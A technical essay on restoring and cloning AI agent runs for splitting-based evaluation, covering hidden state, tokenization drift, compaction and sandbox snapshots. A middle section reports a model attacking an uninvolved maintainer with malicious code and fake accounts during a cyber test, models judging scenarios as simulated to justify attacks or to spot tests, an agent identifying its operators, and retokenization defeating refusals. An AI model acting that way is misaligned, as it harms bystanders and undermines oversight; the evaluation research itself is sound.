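The simulator draws the length of a repair when the repair begins, so the time left is a hidden value that no engineer on site could know. Anyone could have recorded the time elapsed. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) points out that the configuration and the elapsed times are enough. The simulator can discard the hidden value and draw another from those that are still possible. For the repair that has already lasted 20 hours, it would draw a new total between 20 and 24. The clone's repair will usually end at a different moment from the original's, but the possible end times will have the correct probabilities.

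### Redrawing a hidden code

Like the repair time, the code that guards the file is a number that the program has drawn and the agent hasn't seen. If the agent never repeats a guess, it will try three of the five remaining numbers, so its chance of success is 3/5. An exact copy of the machine keeps the code and preserves this chance.

Now suppose the restore recovers the agent's context and the number of guesses left, but restarts the program, which draws a new code from all ten numbers. Half the time the new code is one that the agent has already ruled out and won't try again. The chance of success falls to

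$$\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{3}{5} = \frac{3}{10}$$

An estimate based on these clones includes half as many successes after the level as it should. The error would be hard to notice, because every clone starts without trouble and many succeed.

If the restore instead draws a new code from the five remaining numbers, the chance is 3/5 again. The clone's code differs from its parent's four times out of five, so the clone isn't a faithful copy of the individual run, but this method still gives the right answer on average.

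The general rule is that a restore need not reproduce a hidden fact if it draws that fact from its correct distribution, given the transcript and given that the run reached the level. To prove it, divide the entry state into v, which the restore keeps exactly, and z, which it redraws. Here v includes the transcript. Let γ(v, z) be the probability that an ordinary run enters the level in the state (v, z), and let γ(v) be the sum of γ(v, z) over all z. Among runs that enter the level with v, the hidden fact is z with probability

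$$\mu(z \mid v) = \frac{\gamma(v,z)}{\gamma(v)}$$

The restore discards the old value, which we can call z′, and draws a new one from μ. The frequency with which clones start in the state (v, z) is then proportional to

$$\sum_{z'} \gamma(v,z')\,\mu(z \mid v) = \gamma(v)\,\frac{\gamma(v,z)}{\gamma(v)} = \gamma(v,z)$$

Exact copying would have produced the same frequency. The proof that splitting is unbiased depends on the entry states only through these frequencies, so the same proof applies, whether there is one level or many.

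In simple cases, Bayes' rule gives μ. We multiply the original probability of each value by the probability that it would have led to the observations in the transcript. The agent's choices cancel out because it picked its guesses without seeing the code. In the example, five of the ten numbers are inconsistent with the replies and the other five fit them equally well, so each of those five has probability 1/5.

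Redrawing the code for each clone can give a more precise estimate than copying it exactly. Suppose the agent always guesses upwards from 1 and will try 6, 7 and 8 next. If the evaluator copies the code exactly, the 50 clones of each parent either all succeed or all fail. With 20 parents, the estimated chance of success after the level has a relative error of about 18%. If each clone draws its own code from the remaining five, the relative error is about 2.6%, because the 1,000 clones are separate trials.

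Dengler, Budde and Carnevali found gains from the same mechanism. Redrawing the timers helped most in their largest test system, which had a failure probability of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ and failed only under an unusual combination of timings. It made much less difference in a model of two queues. Redrawing also takes computing time, so the simulator completes fewer runs in a fixed period.

### Where a redraw goes wrong

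The correct distribution describes how often each value occurs over repeated runs of the evaluation, which may differ from what the agent has reason to believe. The program in the example draws a new code every time, but many tasks have one fixed code that the designer chose and the agent equally doesn't know. Redrawing such a code from 6 to 10 would give the agent that guesses upwards a 3/5 chance of success from the level, when its actual chance is 1 if the code is always 7 and 0 if the code is always 9.

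The new value also has to agree with everything that the restore keeps. Suppose the guarded file is encrypted and only the original code can decrypt it. A restore that changes the code in the program but keeps the file makes the task impossible, even for an agent that guesses the new code. The encrypted file is part of v and is compatible with only one code, so a correct redraw would have to return the original. The same is true of a password that the agent has already read, since the transcript rules out every other value.

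Reaching the level can reveal something about the hidden fact. Suppose a monitor that the agent can't see registers the level the first time a guess comes within two of the code. The agent guesses upwards, and the monitor registers the level when it guesses 5. The code must then be 7, because if it were 6, the monitor would have registered the level one guess earlier. The agent will find the code two guesses later, but a redraw based only on the transcript gives it a 3/5 chance. This level breaks the stopping-time condition because the transcript alone doesn't determine whether the run has reached it. An evaluator can satisfy the condition by defining levels from the transcript alone or by including the monitor's record in v.

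A restore may redraw the hidden fact in some clones and keep it in others, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the old value. The simulator built by Dengler, Budde and Carnevali does this for some timers. It draws up to 20 candidates and keeps the old value if none of them is long enough to fit the elapsed time. They show that the result is still unbiased, because the old value has no influence on whether the 20 candidates fit. Compare a restore that keeps codes 6, 7 and 8 and redraws 9 and 10 from the five remaining numbers. For the agent that guesses upwards, this keeps every winning code and gives the losing ones a second chance. Its chance of success rises from 0.6 to

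$$\frac{3}{5} + \frac{2}{5}\times\frac{3}{5} = 0.84$$

Some parts of a state cannot be redrawn. Dengler and colleagues make this point about the total time a simulation has been running, which matters when failure has to occur before a deadline. The simulator can redraw a repair time from its probability distribution, but the time left until the deadline has no distribution, so every copy has to start with the same value. An agent's remaining budget works the same way.

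The most serious practical limit is that someone has to know μ or be able to sample from it. If the unknown is one code out of ten, μ can be calculated in a line of arithmetic. Repeating the recorded actions and discarding attempts whose observations differ from the record can sometimes supply a sample without a formula. But nobody can write down the distribution for the internal state of another company's database or a half-finished program in a machine's memory. If the evaluator has access to the database or program, copying it is usually easier.

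## The agent's share of the state

The agent's half of the state is easier to copy than a database or a running program, at least in principle. A language model with fixed weights assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Sampling settings then determine the final probabilities used to pick the next token. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likelier tokens. An evaluator who has the weights, tokens and settings can therefore give a clone exactly the same probabilities for its next action as its parent had.

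The attention cache normally adds nothing to the state, because the server can recompute it from the weights and the tokens. It holds intermediate values for earlier tokens, which the server keeps in memory so that the model doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. Recomputed values may differ slightly from the originals. Dong and Qin note in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) that two programs can give the same tokens different probabilities because their numerical precision differs. The cache would be extra state only if the server deleted some tokens from the context but kept the cached values of later ones. The model computed those values while the deleted text was still in the context, so they may contain information from it.

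Copying the context preserves the probabilities for only the next action. The harness then builds a new context, and it may use information that the copied one doesn't contain. For this reason, *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents inside their harnesses, counts the harness's own data as part of the hidden state. It describes how the harness selects the messages, a chat template joins them into one string with markers between them, and a tokenizer splits the string into tokens. A restore can go wrong at each of these steps.

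### The same text in different tokens

Most text can be split into tokens in more than one way. He and colleagues give the example of a model that wrote "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving". When the software encoded the same text for the next request, it produced "hav" and "ing". The model can assign different probabilities to the next token after each version, so saved text doesn't fully determine the context. *T1* (2026), a paper on training terminal agents, defines this token drift as what happens when decoding and re-encoding don't return the original tokens. Dong and Qin trace the related term "retokenization drift" to an October 2025 post by the Agent Lightning team.

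Dong and Qin measured how often tokens change when a model's answer is decoded to text and encoded again, using four models' answers to addition and school-maths problems. The highest rate was for a very small model on school maths, where 5.2% of answers changed. No other combination of model and problem type exceeded 0.39%. At most 0.08% of all tokens changed. Agents write much more than these models did, so more of their runs would be affected. At the 0.08% rate, an agent that had written 50,000 tokens would have about 40 changed.

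Most clones would probably behave much the same anyway. Dong and Qin cite research showing that models are largely robust to unusual tokenizations. But they also cite a 2025 finding by Geh and colleagues that an unusual tokenization can get a model to answer an unsafe request it would otherwise refuse. This matters for tests of dangerous tasks, where a refusal can decide whether a run succeeds.

Other steps change the text itself. He and colleagues found that the chat template for Qwen models can remove a marker from earlier reasoning. They also point out that software may repair or reformat a tool call before putting it back into the context. In cases constructed by Dong and Qin, applying the template again preserved the text in two of six, and writing out a tool call again preserved it in none of nine. These cases show that the text can change, but they don't measure how often it does in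 practice.

One remedy is to keep the tokens the model produced. *ProRL Agent* (2026), a training system, does this for all earlier turns and encodes only new messages. But a clone needs the context its parent would have received next, and in many harnesses that context contains re-encoded text. If the model generated "h" and "aving" but the parent would have received "hav" and "ing" after re-encoding, a clone given the original tokens has the wrong context. He et al. make the same objection to training systems that restore the original tokens, because the model is then trained on a prompt it never received.

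The evaluator should therefore send the clone's first request through the same harness, template and tokenizer that the parent would have used. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the evaluator can also log the exact tokens of each request and check that they match. This is harder with a hosted model. *Polar* (2026), a paper on another training system, notes that providers' interfaces may return text, tool calls or reasoning fields instead of the exact tokens. At best, the evaluator can then send identical messages, which works only if the provider has not changed its template or tokenizer.

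### Reasoning that the evaluator cannot read

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the reasoning is in the context when the model chooses its action. Depending on the provider and the template, later requests may include that reasoning, leave it out, or include it in a form that the customer can't read.

Clones should drop old reasoning if ordinary runs do, and nothing is lost. If ordinary runs keep it, a clone without it may lack a plan that its parent wrote nowhere else. An encrypted copy is enough, because an evaluator can save it and return it unchanged without knowing what it contains, for as long as the provider accepts it. According to Bolin's description of Codex, the harness can send earlier reasoning back to OpenAI's servers in encrypted form. An evaluator can't save reasoning that the provider doesn't return in any form.

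A summary of the agent's reasoning can't replace the original. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found this while investigating a security incident. In simulated replications that used summarised reasoning, 15% to 45% of transcripts contained refusals to continue, depending on the model. The researchers attribute these refusals to the separate model that wrote the summaries. A clone rebuilt from such a transcript would read a refusal that its parent never wrote. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the evaluator's own server generates the reasoning and can store every token.

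### When the context is shorter than the transcript

Long runs can outgrow the context window, the largest number of tokens that a model can read at once. The harness then trims old messages or replaces them with a summary, a step called compaction. The transcript may still contain everything, but the model reads only the summary and whatever came after it. Compaction, sub-agents and re-encoding can all break a run's token sequence. In the coding-agent training runs of He and colleagues, only 36% of runs stayed in one continuous sequence, and the average run broke into 2.4 pieces.

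A clone started from the full transcript can therefore remember things its parent had lost, such as the trimmed guesses in the guessing game.

Writing a new summary from the transcript isn't safe either, because a model usually writes the summary and could write a different one each time. If the run reaches the level just before compaction, each clone can get a new summary, since the summary is then part of what happens next. But if the agent has already used a password it read in the old summary, a new summary might leave the password out, even though the agent's recorded actions show that the old one included it. Using the new summary would then be the same mistake as redrawing the hidden code without regard to the guesses already made.

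The simplest solution is to save the context when the run reaches the level. An evaluator who controls the harness can do this with any model. Open weights matter only if the provider summarises the context on its own servers, because the evaluator can then save only what the provider returns.

### What AISI restored after its July 2026 incident

In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. AISI later replayed the run from just before the submission to find out what would have stopped the model.

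The replay restored a summary of the run, but not the full context or any of the machines. Järviniemi and colleagues ran the evaluation's usual compaction process on the transcript, edited the summary and let the model continue from it. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of the model's tool calls, using information from the original transcripts where it could. The summary mentions hosted files, a saved browser login and monitoring scripts on the agent's machine, but in the replay these existed only as text.

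The compaction process had used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and services, as if they were part of the exercise. AISI corrected this in every version before the experiment itself, so even the version without further changes differed from what the model would have read after an ordinary compaction.

This was reasonable because AISI wanted to compare versions of the summary that all shared the same reconstruction. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the scope of the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. An evaluator who splits a run therefore can't judge the effect of a change to the context by how much text it alters. The replays also don't estimate how often the original run would have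 continued to an attack from that point, because they started from a different state.

### Memory, sub-agents, budgets and the model version

An agent's share of the state also includes several items outside the current context. An evaluator can save most of them, but has to know they exist.

| Item | Can the evaluator save it? | Does an open-weight model remove the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory files | Yes, if the evaluator controls where the harness keeps them | No |
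| Sub-agents | Yes, but each has its own context and may be in the middle of a task | Only for hidden reasoning |
| Token, step and time budgets | Yes, by saving the harness's counters | No |
| Conversation stored by the provider | Only if the provider lets clones branch from a fixed point | Yes, if the evaluator's server stores it |
| Model version | No, though some providers may offer a fixed version | Yes, if the evaluator keeps the weights and serving software |

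Memory files carry information from one session to the next. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on what agents retain, including open tasks, permissions, credentials and conditions that trigger an action. It finds more research on storing and retrieving this information than on recovering it, and describes rollback as the rarest capability.

The evaluator has to save the agent's memory at the same moment as the rest of the entry state. Otherwise, the parent could continue after the snapshot, solve the task and write the solution in its notes, and a clone started later with those notes would already have the answer.

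Some recovery systems pass on this kind of information deliberately. After a restore, Guo and colleagues' system adds a description of the restored environment and the results of earlier attempts to the agent's context. In *SPROUT*, the model studies its failed attempts and the test feedback, then writes the first turn of each new branch. With Kimi K3, this raised the success rate on a coding benchmark from 72.3% for a single attempt to 98.2%. The paper notes that such results don't measure unassisted performance. In splitting, advice from earlier failures would break the rule that a clone continues under the same conditions as an ordinary run.

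Sub-agents are agents that the main agent starts to handle parts of a task. If one is still working when the run reaches a level, the evaluator must either save its context and unfinished actions or wait for it to finish. Waiting is usually simpler, and the estimate stays unbiased for the same reason as when an agent logs in halfway through a long command. If the whole run ends during the wait, its result must count R times, as if all R clones had ended that way.

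Budgets can change the result substantially. AISI reports on its blog that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes both its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The context window is also a budget. In separate simulated tests without compaction, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached its one-million-token context limit in 153 of 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have taken more unsanctioned actions in longer tests.

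A clone therefore has to inherit a nearly full context if its parent had one. *SPROUT* branches only where the context has enough room for a continuation, which makes sense for training. In splitting, the same rule would exclude the runs with the longest histories and skew the sample of entry states.

When the provider stores the conversation, the harness may send only the newest message and an identifier. If the identifier refers to a fixed point in the conversation, fifty clones can all continue from it. If it refers to a conversation that keeps growing, the first clone's messages become part of the second clone's history.

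The provider may also replace the model without changing its name. Clones started after the change then follow different probabilities from their parents, and the saved context doesn't record the change. It helps to request a fixed version, if the provider offers one, and to start the clones soon after the snapshot. The filters around the model also have to stay the same. AISI, for example, ran its tests with the cybersecurity classifiers switched off, and a clone run with them on could be blocked where its parent would have continued.

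### Signs of a restore

A restore can also give a clone information that its parent didn't have. Suppose the parent checked the date on Monday, and the clone starts from the same context on Thursday. When the clone next checks the date, it finds that three days have passed between two actions, and it may conclude that someone is testing it.

Some evidence suggests that models treat dates as a sign of simulation. When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, one of the model's arguments for a simulation was that the timestamps showed 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues found this argument in 12% of responses. The date was correct, since Anthropic deployed the model in June 2026.

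Models also notice other oddities in a reconstructed run. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of its replays because the model showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. In the separate simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. In 9% of its replays of the incident, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool calls were simulated, so it is less of a concern here.

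Signs of a simulation could make a clone more or less cautious than its parent. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating that the target was simulated, so a clone that notices such signs might take risks that its parent would have avoided. But models generally didn't attack when they suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). More recent Anthropic models showed more of this suspicion and attacked less often, and AISI couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

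None of these experiments isolates the effect of a jump in time. AISI didn't vary the gap between the original run and the replay, and the replay differed from the original in many other ways. An evaluator could test the effect by giving two groups of clones the same context and machine, with the date continuing from the snapshot in one group and jumping to the present in the other. Open weights wouldn't prevent the problem, because the agent can find the date in its surroundings.

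Removing dates from the context may not be enough to hide a restore either. In another test, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to conceal who was running it. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

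## The machine's share of the state

A clone needs both the right context and a machine that matches it. Suppose an agent reaches a level after editing some source code, installing a package, filling a database and starting a server that holds a login session in memory. The context may mention all four, but the clone can use only what the restore brings back. Restores differ mainly in how much of the machine they cover.

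| What the restore saves | Usual method | What the clone finds on its machine |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | The harness stores messages and task progress | None of the four, if the machine is new |
| Workspace files | A patch or a hidden code repository | The edited source code |
| Whole disk | A snapshot of the machine's filesystem | The code, the package and the database |
| Disk, memory and processes | A snapshot of the running machine | All four, including the login session |

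### What each kind of restore loses

Saving only the conversation is easiest, because the harness already holds it. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that save and restore agents. One of them, LangGraph, saves the messages, intermediate results and pending steps after each stage of a workflow, but not files or programs. A clone's starting point then depends on its machine. On a fresh machine, the clone remembers work that is missing from the disk, while on its parent's machine it finds everything the parent did after the level, possibly including the finished task.

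Many coding tools save the workspace, meaning the project's own files. Cline and Hermes, two agents in the study, copy these files into a hidden repository managed by Git, the standard version-control program. Neither saves installed packages, running programs or files elsewhere on the disk. Hermes also skips any file larger than 10 MB, so an agent that had downloaded a large dataset would lose it. Both save at points set by the tool, such as just before or after an edit, and a run may reach a level at some other time.

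A whole-disk snapshot adds packages, system settings and databases stored as files. Restoring one is like switching a computer back on after a power cut. The files are there, but anything programs held only in memory is gone. In the example, the clone would have to start the server and log in again, and it might no longer have the password.

The most complete restores bring back memory and running processes as well. E2B, a commercial service, pauses a sandbox briefly while it copies the disk and memory, and can then start any number of new sandboxes from the copy. But if the harness runs outside the sandbox, the copy doesn't include the agent's context, and the evaluator has to save it separately at the same point. In their comparison of existing systems, Guo and colleagues, who built *Planarian*, list E2B among those that save files and processes without keeping them consistent with the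 context.

### Why container checkpoints were unreliable

Copying a running program is harder than copying a file because the operating system's kernel keeps part of the program's state, including its process number, open files, network connections and links to other processes. A copy of the program's memory doesn't include this state, so a restore has to recreate it.

Zainullina and colleagues faced this problem in 2025 with Docker containers, which give a group of processes their own view of the files while sharing the host's kernel. They call an environment non-serializable if its state can't be saved at an arbitrary step and reloaded, and if every action changes that state in place, perhaps irreversibly. Nobody can roll back, copy or branch from such an environment, which rules out splitting as well.

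Docker can save a running container through CRIU, a program that writes processes to disk and rebuilds them later. But Zainullina and colleagues report that this might not preserve memory shared between processes, or the channels they use to exchange data. Their agent could also start background processes that started others. After a restore, these could have new process numbers and broken links to their parents. If a server's process number changes, a script that saved the old number to stop the server later will stop nothing, or stop the wrong program.

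Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, view CRIU more favorably. They say it captures threads, process numbers and open files, and object mainly that it is slow and needs administrator rights. They are more critical of fork, the standard Unix call for duplicating a process. Fork is almost instant, but it copies only the thread that calls it, so the copy of a program with several threads can crash or freeze.

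Their own system avoids the problem by running the container on gVisor, an ordinary program that does the kernel's job for everything inside the container. gVisor keeps the records of process numbers and connections in its own memory, where the system can copy them along with everything else. The system can duplicate a whole running container, and the copies share memory until one of them changes it. With a commercial chip-design tool, this cut the time to make a clone from 86.5 seconds to 1.03. For splitting, an evaluator could duplicate the container when a run reaches the level, pause one copy and make all the clones from that.

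### Saving files and processes as one pair

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that keeps CRIU but controls when it runs. The sandbox saves the files and processes together when the agent's worker process has finished one action and is waiting for the next command. No file is half-written at that point.

DeltaBox presents the files as a stack of layers, and only the top layer is writable. To save a version, it freezes the top layer and adds an empty one above it. To restore that version, it selects the layers that made it up and adds an empty one on top. Later changes go into the new layer, so the saved version stays intact.

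To save the processes, the worker duplicates itself with fork, and DeltaBox freezes one of the two copies as a template. DeltaBox restores the processes by duplicating the template. In the background, it also writes a CRIU image to disk, which it uses if the template has been removed to free memory or if the agent had other threads or programs running when the processes were saved. During a restore, the worker gets no command until both the files and the processes are in place.

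Dong and colleagues give two reasons for restoring files and processes together. If only the files are restored, a running program may still hold contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. If only the processes are restored, they work on files that don't match their restored state. Both claims are plausible, but the part of the paper's own evaluation cited for support reports 61 checks on the file layer. It doesn't test what breaks when files or processes are restored alone, and it doesn't compare success rates.

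A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average from a template and 9.29 milliseconds from a CRIU image. On the same workload, Dong and colleagues measured 425 milliseconds for E2B. A method that copied the files back, restarted the agent and repeated its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds.

These differences matter in a tree search, which may go back to an earlier point after almost every step, but much less in splitting. The running example has 20 entry states and 1,000 clones. Even at E2B's speed, the restores would take about seven minutes in total, while each run may last hours. An evaluator can therefore usually choose a restore method by which parts of the state it covers rather than by its speed.

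DeltaBox runs many branches inside one virtual machine and doesn't save the parts they share, which are the machine's kernel and any files outside the task repository that DeltaBox manages. If a branch changed a system file, the change would survive a restore, and other branches on the same machine could read it. DeltaBox saves running processes, which a disk snapshot loses, but it can miss files that a disk snapshot would keep.

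DeltaBox can also save the machine before running tests and restore it afterwards. This would be useful to an evaluator because checking whether a run has reached a level can change the machine. For example, a test suite may leave behind temporary files that no ordinary run would contain. The same precaution would suit any level that the evaluator can only detect by running something.

### When the disk is enough

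*SPROUT* does not need to save memory because it forbids background processes and it branches only between turns. Each run has its own small virtual machine, and the snapshot covers the machine's whole filesystem, including packages and build products outside the project. To restore a run, *SPROUT* starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk and reloads the matching context.

It stores only the parts of the disk that changed during each turn, and each branch writes its own changes separately. This makes saving after every turn practical, whereas the paper calls the storage needed for full memory snapshots unacceptable on long tasks. That objection is weaker for splitting, which needs snapshots only when runs reach a level (20 snapshots in the running example).

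The ban on background processes removes most of what a disk snapshot would lose, but perhaps not all. A command can finish and still leave something in memory. On Linux, files in the directory /dev/shm normally exist only in memory, and many kernel settings return to their defaults when the machine restarts. An agent that stored a key in /dev/shm would find it on the next turn of an ordinary run, but a clone restored from a disk snapshot wouldn't. An evaluator who relies on disk snapshots could check that such directories are empty before saving, or block access to them in all runs. Blocking access, like banning background processes, means that the estimate describes a restricted agent.

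### A database outside the repository

*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared restores by how often agents succeeded afterward. Graviet works at Daytona, whose sandboxes the experiment used. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a low-cost model.

Researchers built a repair task in which part of the agent's progress was in a database outside the code repository, and the agent couldn't pass the final check without it. They froze a snapshot partway through and started new agents in three ways, five times each, with 200,000 tokens per attempt.

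| Starting point | Successes |
|---|---|
| Original machine, no earlier progress | 0 of 5 |
| Original machine with the saved source-code changes | 0 of 5 |
| Full snapshot of the machine | 4 of 5 |

The successful attempts used only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens, so the other agents didn't fail because their budget was slightly too small. With five attempts per group, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the last two rows about 5% of the time. But the mechanism is clear enough to make the result believable. The source patch left out something the task required, and the agents couldn't rebuild it.

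The experiment doesn't show that saving memory helped. The database was in SQLite, which normally keeps its data in an ordinary file, so a whole-disk snapshot, which Graviet and Shah didn't test, would probably have worked as well. DeltaBox might have missed the file because it was in a system directory, not the repository.

On a different task, nearly all the progress was in the project's files, and saving less than a full snapshot was enough. Agents that started from a source patch or from repeated commands succeeded on all four attempts, while those with full snapshots often ran out of budget. The patch contained everything that mattered for that task. To rely on a patch, an evaluator would need to know in advance that this was true of every entry state, and a single run that had installed something outside the project's files would make it false.

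### A restored machine with a fresh context

Each new agent in these experiments got its parent's machine but not its parent's context, so it had to rediscover how the project worked, how to run the tests and what the previous agent had been trying to do. Graviet and Shah inspected one such agent that used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful attempt from the beginning of the task had used about 90,000 tokens over 11 steps.

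The one failure with a full snapshot of the database task was of this kind. The database was present, and the agent read the instructions for the last change to it, but then started the server and declared the task complete without making the change. Its parent's context might have shown it that this step was still outstanding.

In splitting, a clone that starts with a fresh context is in a different state from its parent, however good the snapshot is. The clone's chance of success could fall, because it may waste its budget rediscovering what its parent had learned, or rise, because it also loses any wrong idea its parent had settled on.

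In the main experiment, Graviet and Shah gave each method one million tokens per trial and ran five trials on each of five tasks. Fresh retries solved 17 of the 25, and branching from snapshots solved 6. This is a poor result for their search method, but it is little evidence about splitting. Unlike splitting, their method used a simple score based on file edits and test runs to choose which snapshots to continue from, and its branches had to share a budget with the attempt they came from.

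### How often restores go wrong

Graviet and Shah designed their database task so that a partial restore would fail. Wu and colleagues tested five of the systems they had examined to find out how often restores go wrong on ordinary tasks. They ran 347 tasks from two existing benchmarks in all five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions, all with the model DeepSeek-v4. The tasks involve terminal commands, databases and a simulated household.

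The researchers let each execution finish, then picked one saved point at random, restored it with the system's own mechanism and, where necessary, reran the later steps. A group of AI agents reconstructed which steps depended on which pieces of state, predicted what the restore would break and checked the predictions against what happened. Manual inspection of every case found 99.5% of these judgements correct.

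The study sorts the faults into five kinds, and one execution could have several:

- **Missing internal state** (67.2% of executions). The saved point left out something on the agent's side, such as a file or a running program, and after the restore it was in a different version.
- **Mutually inconsistent state** (28.2%). The restore combined parts from different moments, for example a record that the tests had passed with the code from before the fix.
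- **Changed outside state** (11.4%). The saved state relied on something outside the system that had since changed.
- **Divergent re-execution** (67.7%). When the agent ran the later steps again from the same point, the result was different.
- **Forgotten outside effects** (2.3%). An action had a lasting effect outside the system, but the restored agent had no record of it.

The rates depend heavily on what each system saves. The percentages below come from the study's counts, with 347 executions per system.

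| System | What it saves | Missing | Inconsistent | Changed outside | Divergent | Forgotten effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation and progress | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Conversation and progress | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Workspace files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Workspace files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | Disk, memory and processes | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |

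E2B's full snapshots had no missing or inconsistent internal state in 347 executions. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, but the contrast with the other four systems is too large to be chance. This is the best evidence so far that an evaluator should save the whole running machine. Saving the machine doesn't help with anything outside it, and in 55 of the E2B executions the saved state relied on something external that had changed.

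Other zeros in the table are less reassuring. LangGraph and CrewAI had no inconsistent state because they save only their own records, all at the same moment. CrewAI had no trouble with changed outside state because it saved at the start of a task, before the agent depended on anything outside. A clone started from that point would have to redo nearly all the work.

Saving more didn't always reduce the number of faults. Hermes and Cline save files as well as some of the conversation, so they can restore the two to different points, a fault LangGraph didn't have. Hermes restores the files from the chosen point but rewinds the conversation by only one turn. If the chosen point is ten turns back, the agent remembers nine turns of work that the files no longer contain. Cline lets the user restore the files, the conversation or both, so an evaluator could avoid many of these mismatches by always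 choosing both.

### What counts as a fault

Wu and colleagues study security and count a difference only if it is security-relevant. They define this broadly, to include any piece of state that can make the task fail or alter its outcome if changed. Before the restore, the AI agents decided which state qualified. This keeps differences that couldn't matter from inflating the rates.

This is close to what an evaluator wants to know, but the definition covers any difference that *can* alter the outcome, however little it changes the chance of success. The 67.2% is therefore not an estimate of bias. A missing package that the agent reinstalls in one command counts as one fault, and so does a lost password that it can never recover.

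Divergent re-execution is a risk in crash recovery, because an approval given for one course of action may carry over to another. Wu and colleagues reran the later steps three times from the same point and counted a fault if a relevant result changed. Splitting, however, copies a run so that its clones can turn out differently, so the divergence behind the 67.7% figure is not a defect as long as the clones diverge with the right probabilities.

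The rate for forgotten outside effects is low mainly because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects outside the machine. In a separate experiment on 96 workflows built around such effects, recovery failed in more than 90% of cases. The tasks evaluators most want to test, such as acquiring resources, probably resemble those workflows more than the benchmarks.

### Whether restored runs succeed equally often

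None of these papers tests whether a restored run has the same chance of success as the run it came from, and their purposes gave little reason to. *SPROUT* and DeltaBox serve search and training, TimeTravelContainer helps agents explore alternatives, and *Planarian* helps them undo mistakes. All four are judged on speed, memory use or the number of tasks solved. A restore that happened to make success more likely would be welcome in a search, but it would make the estimate too high in splitting.

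In *SPROUT*, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of a set of coding tasks at the first attempt. When *SPROUT* returned to earlier points in the failed runs and continued without a hint, the total rose only to 49.6%. This small increase isn't evidence of poor restores, because even perfect copies would have had a different success rate from ordinary runs. All the branches came from runs that had already failed, and the model chose where to branch after reading the test results.

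Graviet and Shah measured success after different restores, but they compared the restores only with each other. They had no group of agents that continued from the snapshot with their original context, so a result of 4 out of 5 could be higher or lower than the original run's chance of success at that point.

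## Chance, repeated seeds and replayed actions

A clone should have the same chance of success as its parent, but it shouldn't simply repeat what its parent did. If all 50 clones of a run took the same actions and got the same results, the evaluator would learn nothing from cloning the run. Two continuations can differ in two separate ways, though engineers tend to call both "nondeterminism".

Some chance enters after the branch point, for example when the software draws the model's next token. Splitting needs this chance because it lets one clone succeed where another fails. Other uncertainty comes from a fact that was settled before the branch point but that nobody recorded, such as the code in the guessing game. That fact is part of the state, so a restore has to keep it or redraw it from the correct distribution.

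People who restore agents after a crash mostly want the restored run to match the original exactly. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual protections against repeating an action assume a retried request will be identical to the original, but a restored agent tends to write a slightly different one. Wu and colleagues counted this divergence as a fault, but splitting depends on it, and Zheng and colleagues accept that it can be legitimate exploration.

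*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) distinguishes exact replay from equality in distribution. Exact replay means that two continuations match bit for bit when given the same random numbers, while equality in distribution means that independent continuations have the same probabilities. Exact replay helps to explain why one particular run failed, but splitting needs only equality in distribution.

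Fresh chance and settled facts are harder to tell apart on a computer, because most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which calculates a long sequence from a starting value called the seed. The seed and the current position in the sequence determine every later number. But if nothing in the run so far gives a hint of the next number, a restore can redraw it, just as the simulator could redraw the end of a half-finished repair. In practice, this means giving each clone a new seed. The exception is a task whose own code sets the same seed in every run, because its random numbers are a fixed part of the task and a new seed would change them.

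### When clones share a seed

A snapshot of a machine's memory includes the current state of its random number generators. If the model's sampling seed is also copied, and the server reproduces its output exactly, all 50 clones of a parent may do the same thing.

The estimate from fixed splitting is still correct on average. Each clone continues with numbers that its parent had not yet used, so each clone taken alone succeeds with probability h(x), and the proof doesn't need the clones to be independent. But a parent's 50 clones carry only as much information as one. In the running example, each of the 20 parents now produces either 50 successes or none. Dividing by 1,000 × 50 makes each block of 50 successes count as one success out of 1,000, as in direct sampling. The relative error is 66%, compared with 24% for independent clones that all have the same h(x).

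An evaluator could easily miss this. If two parents succeed, 100 of the 1,000 clones succeed, and a formula that treats the clones as independent gives a relative error of about 10% for the success rate after the level.

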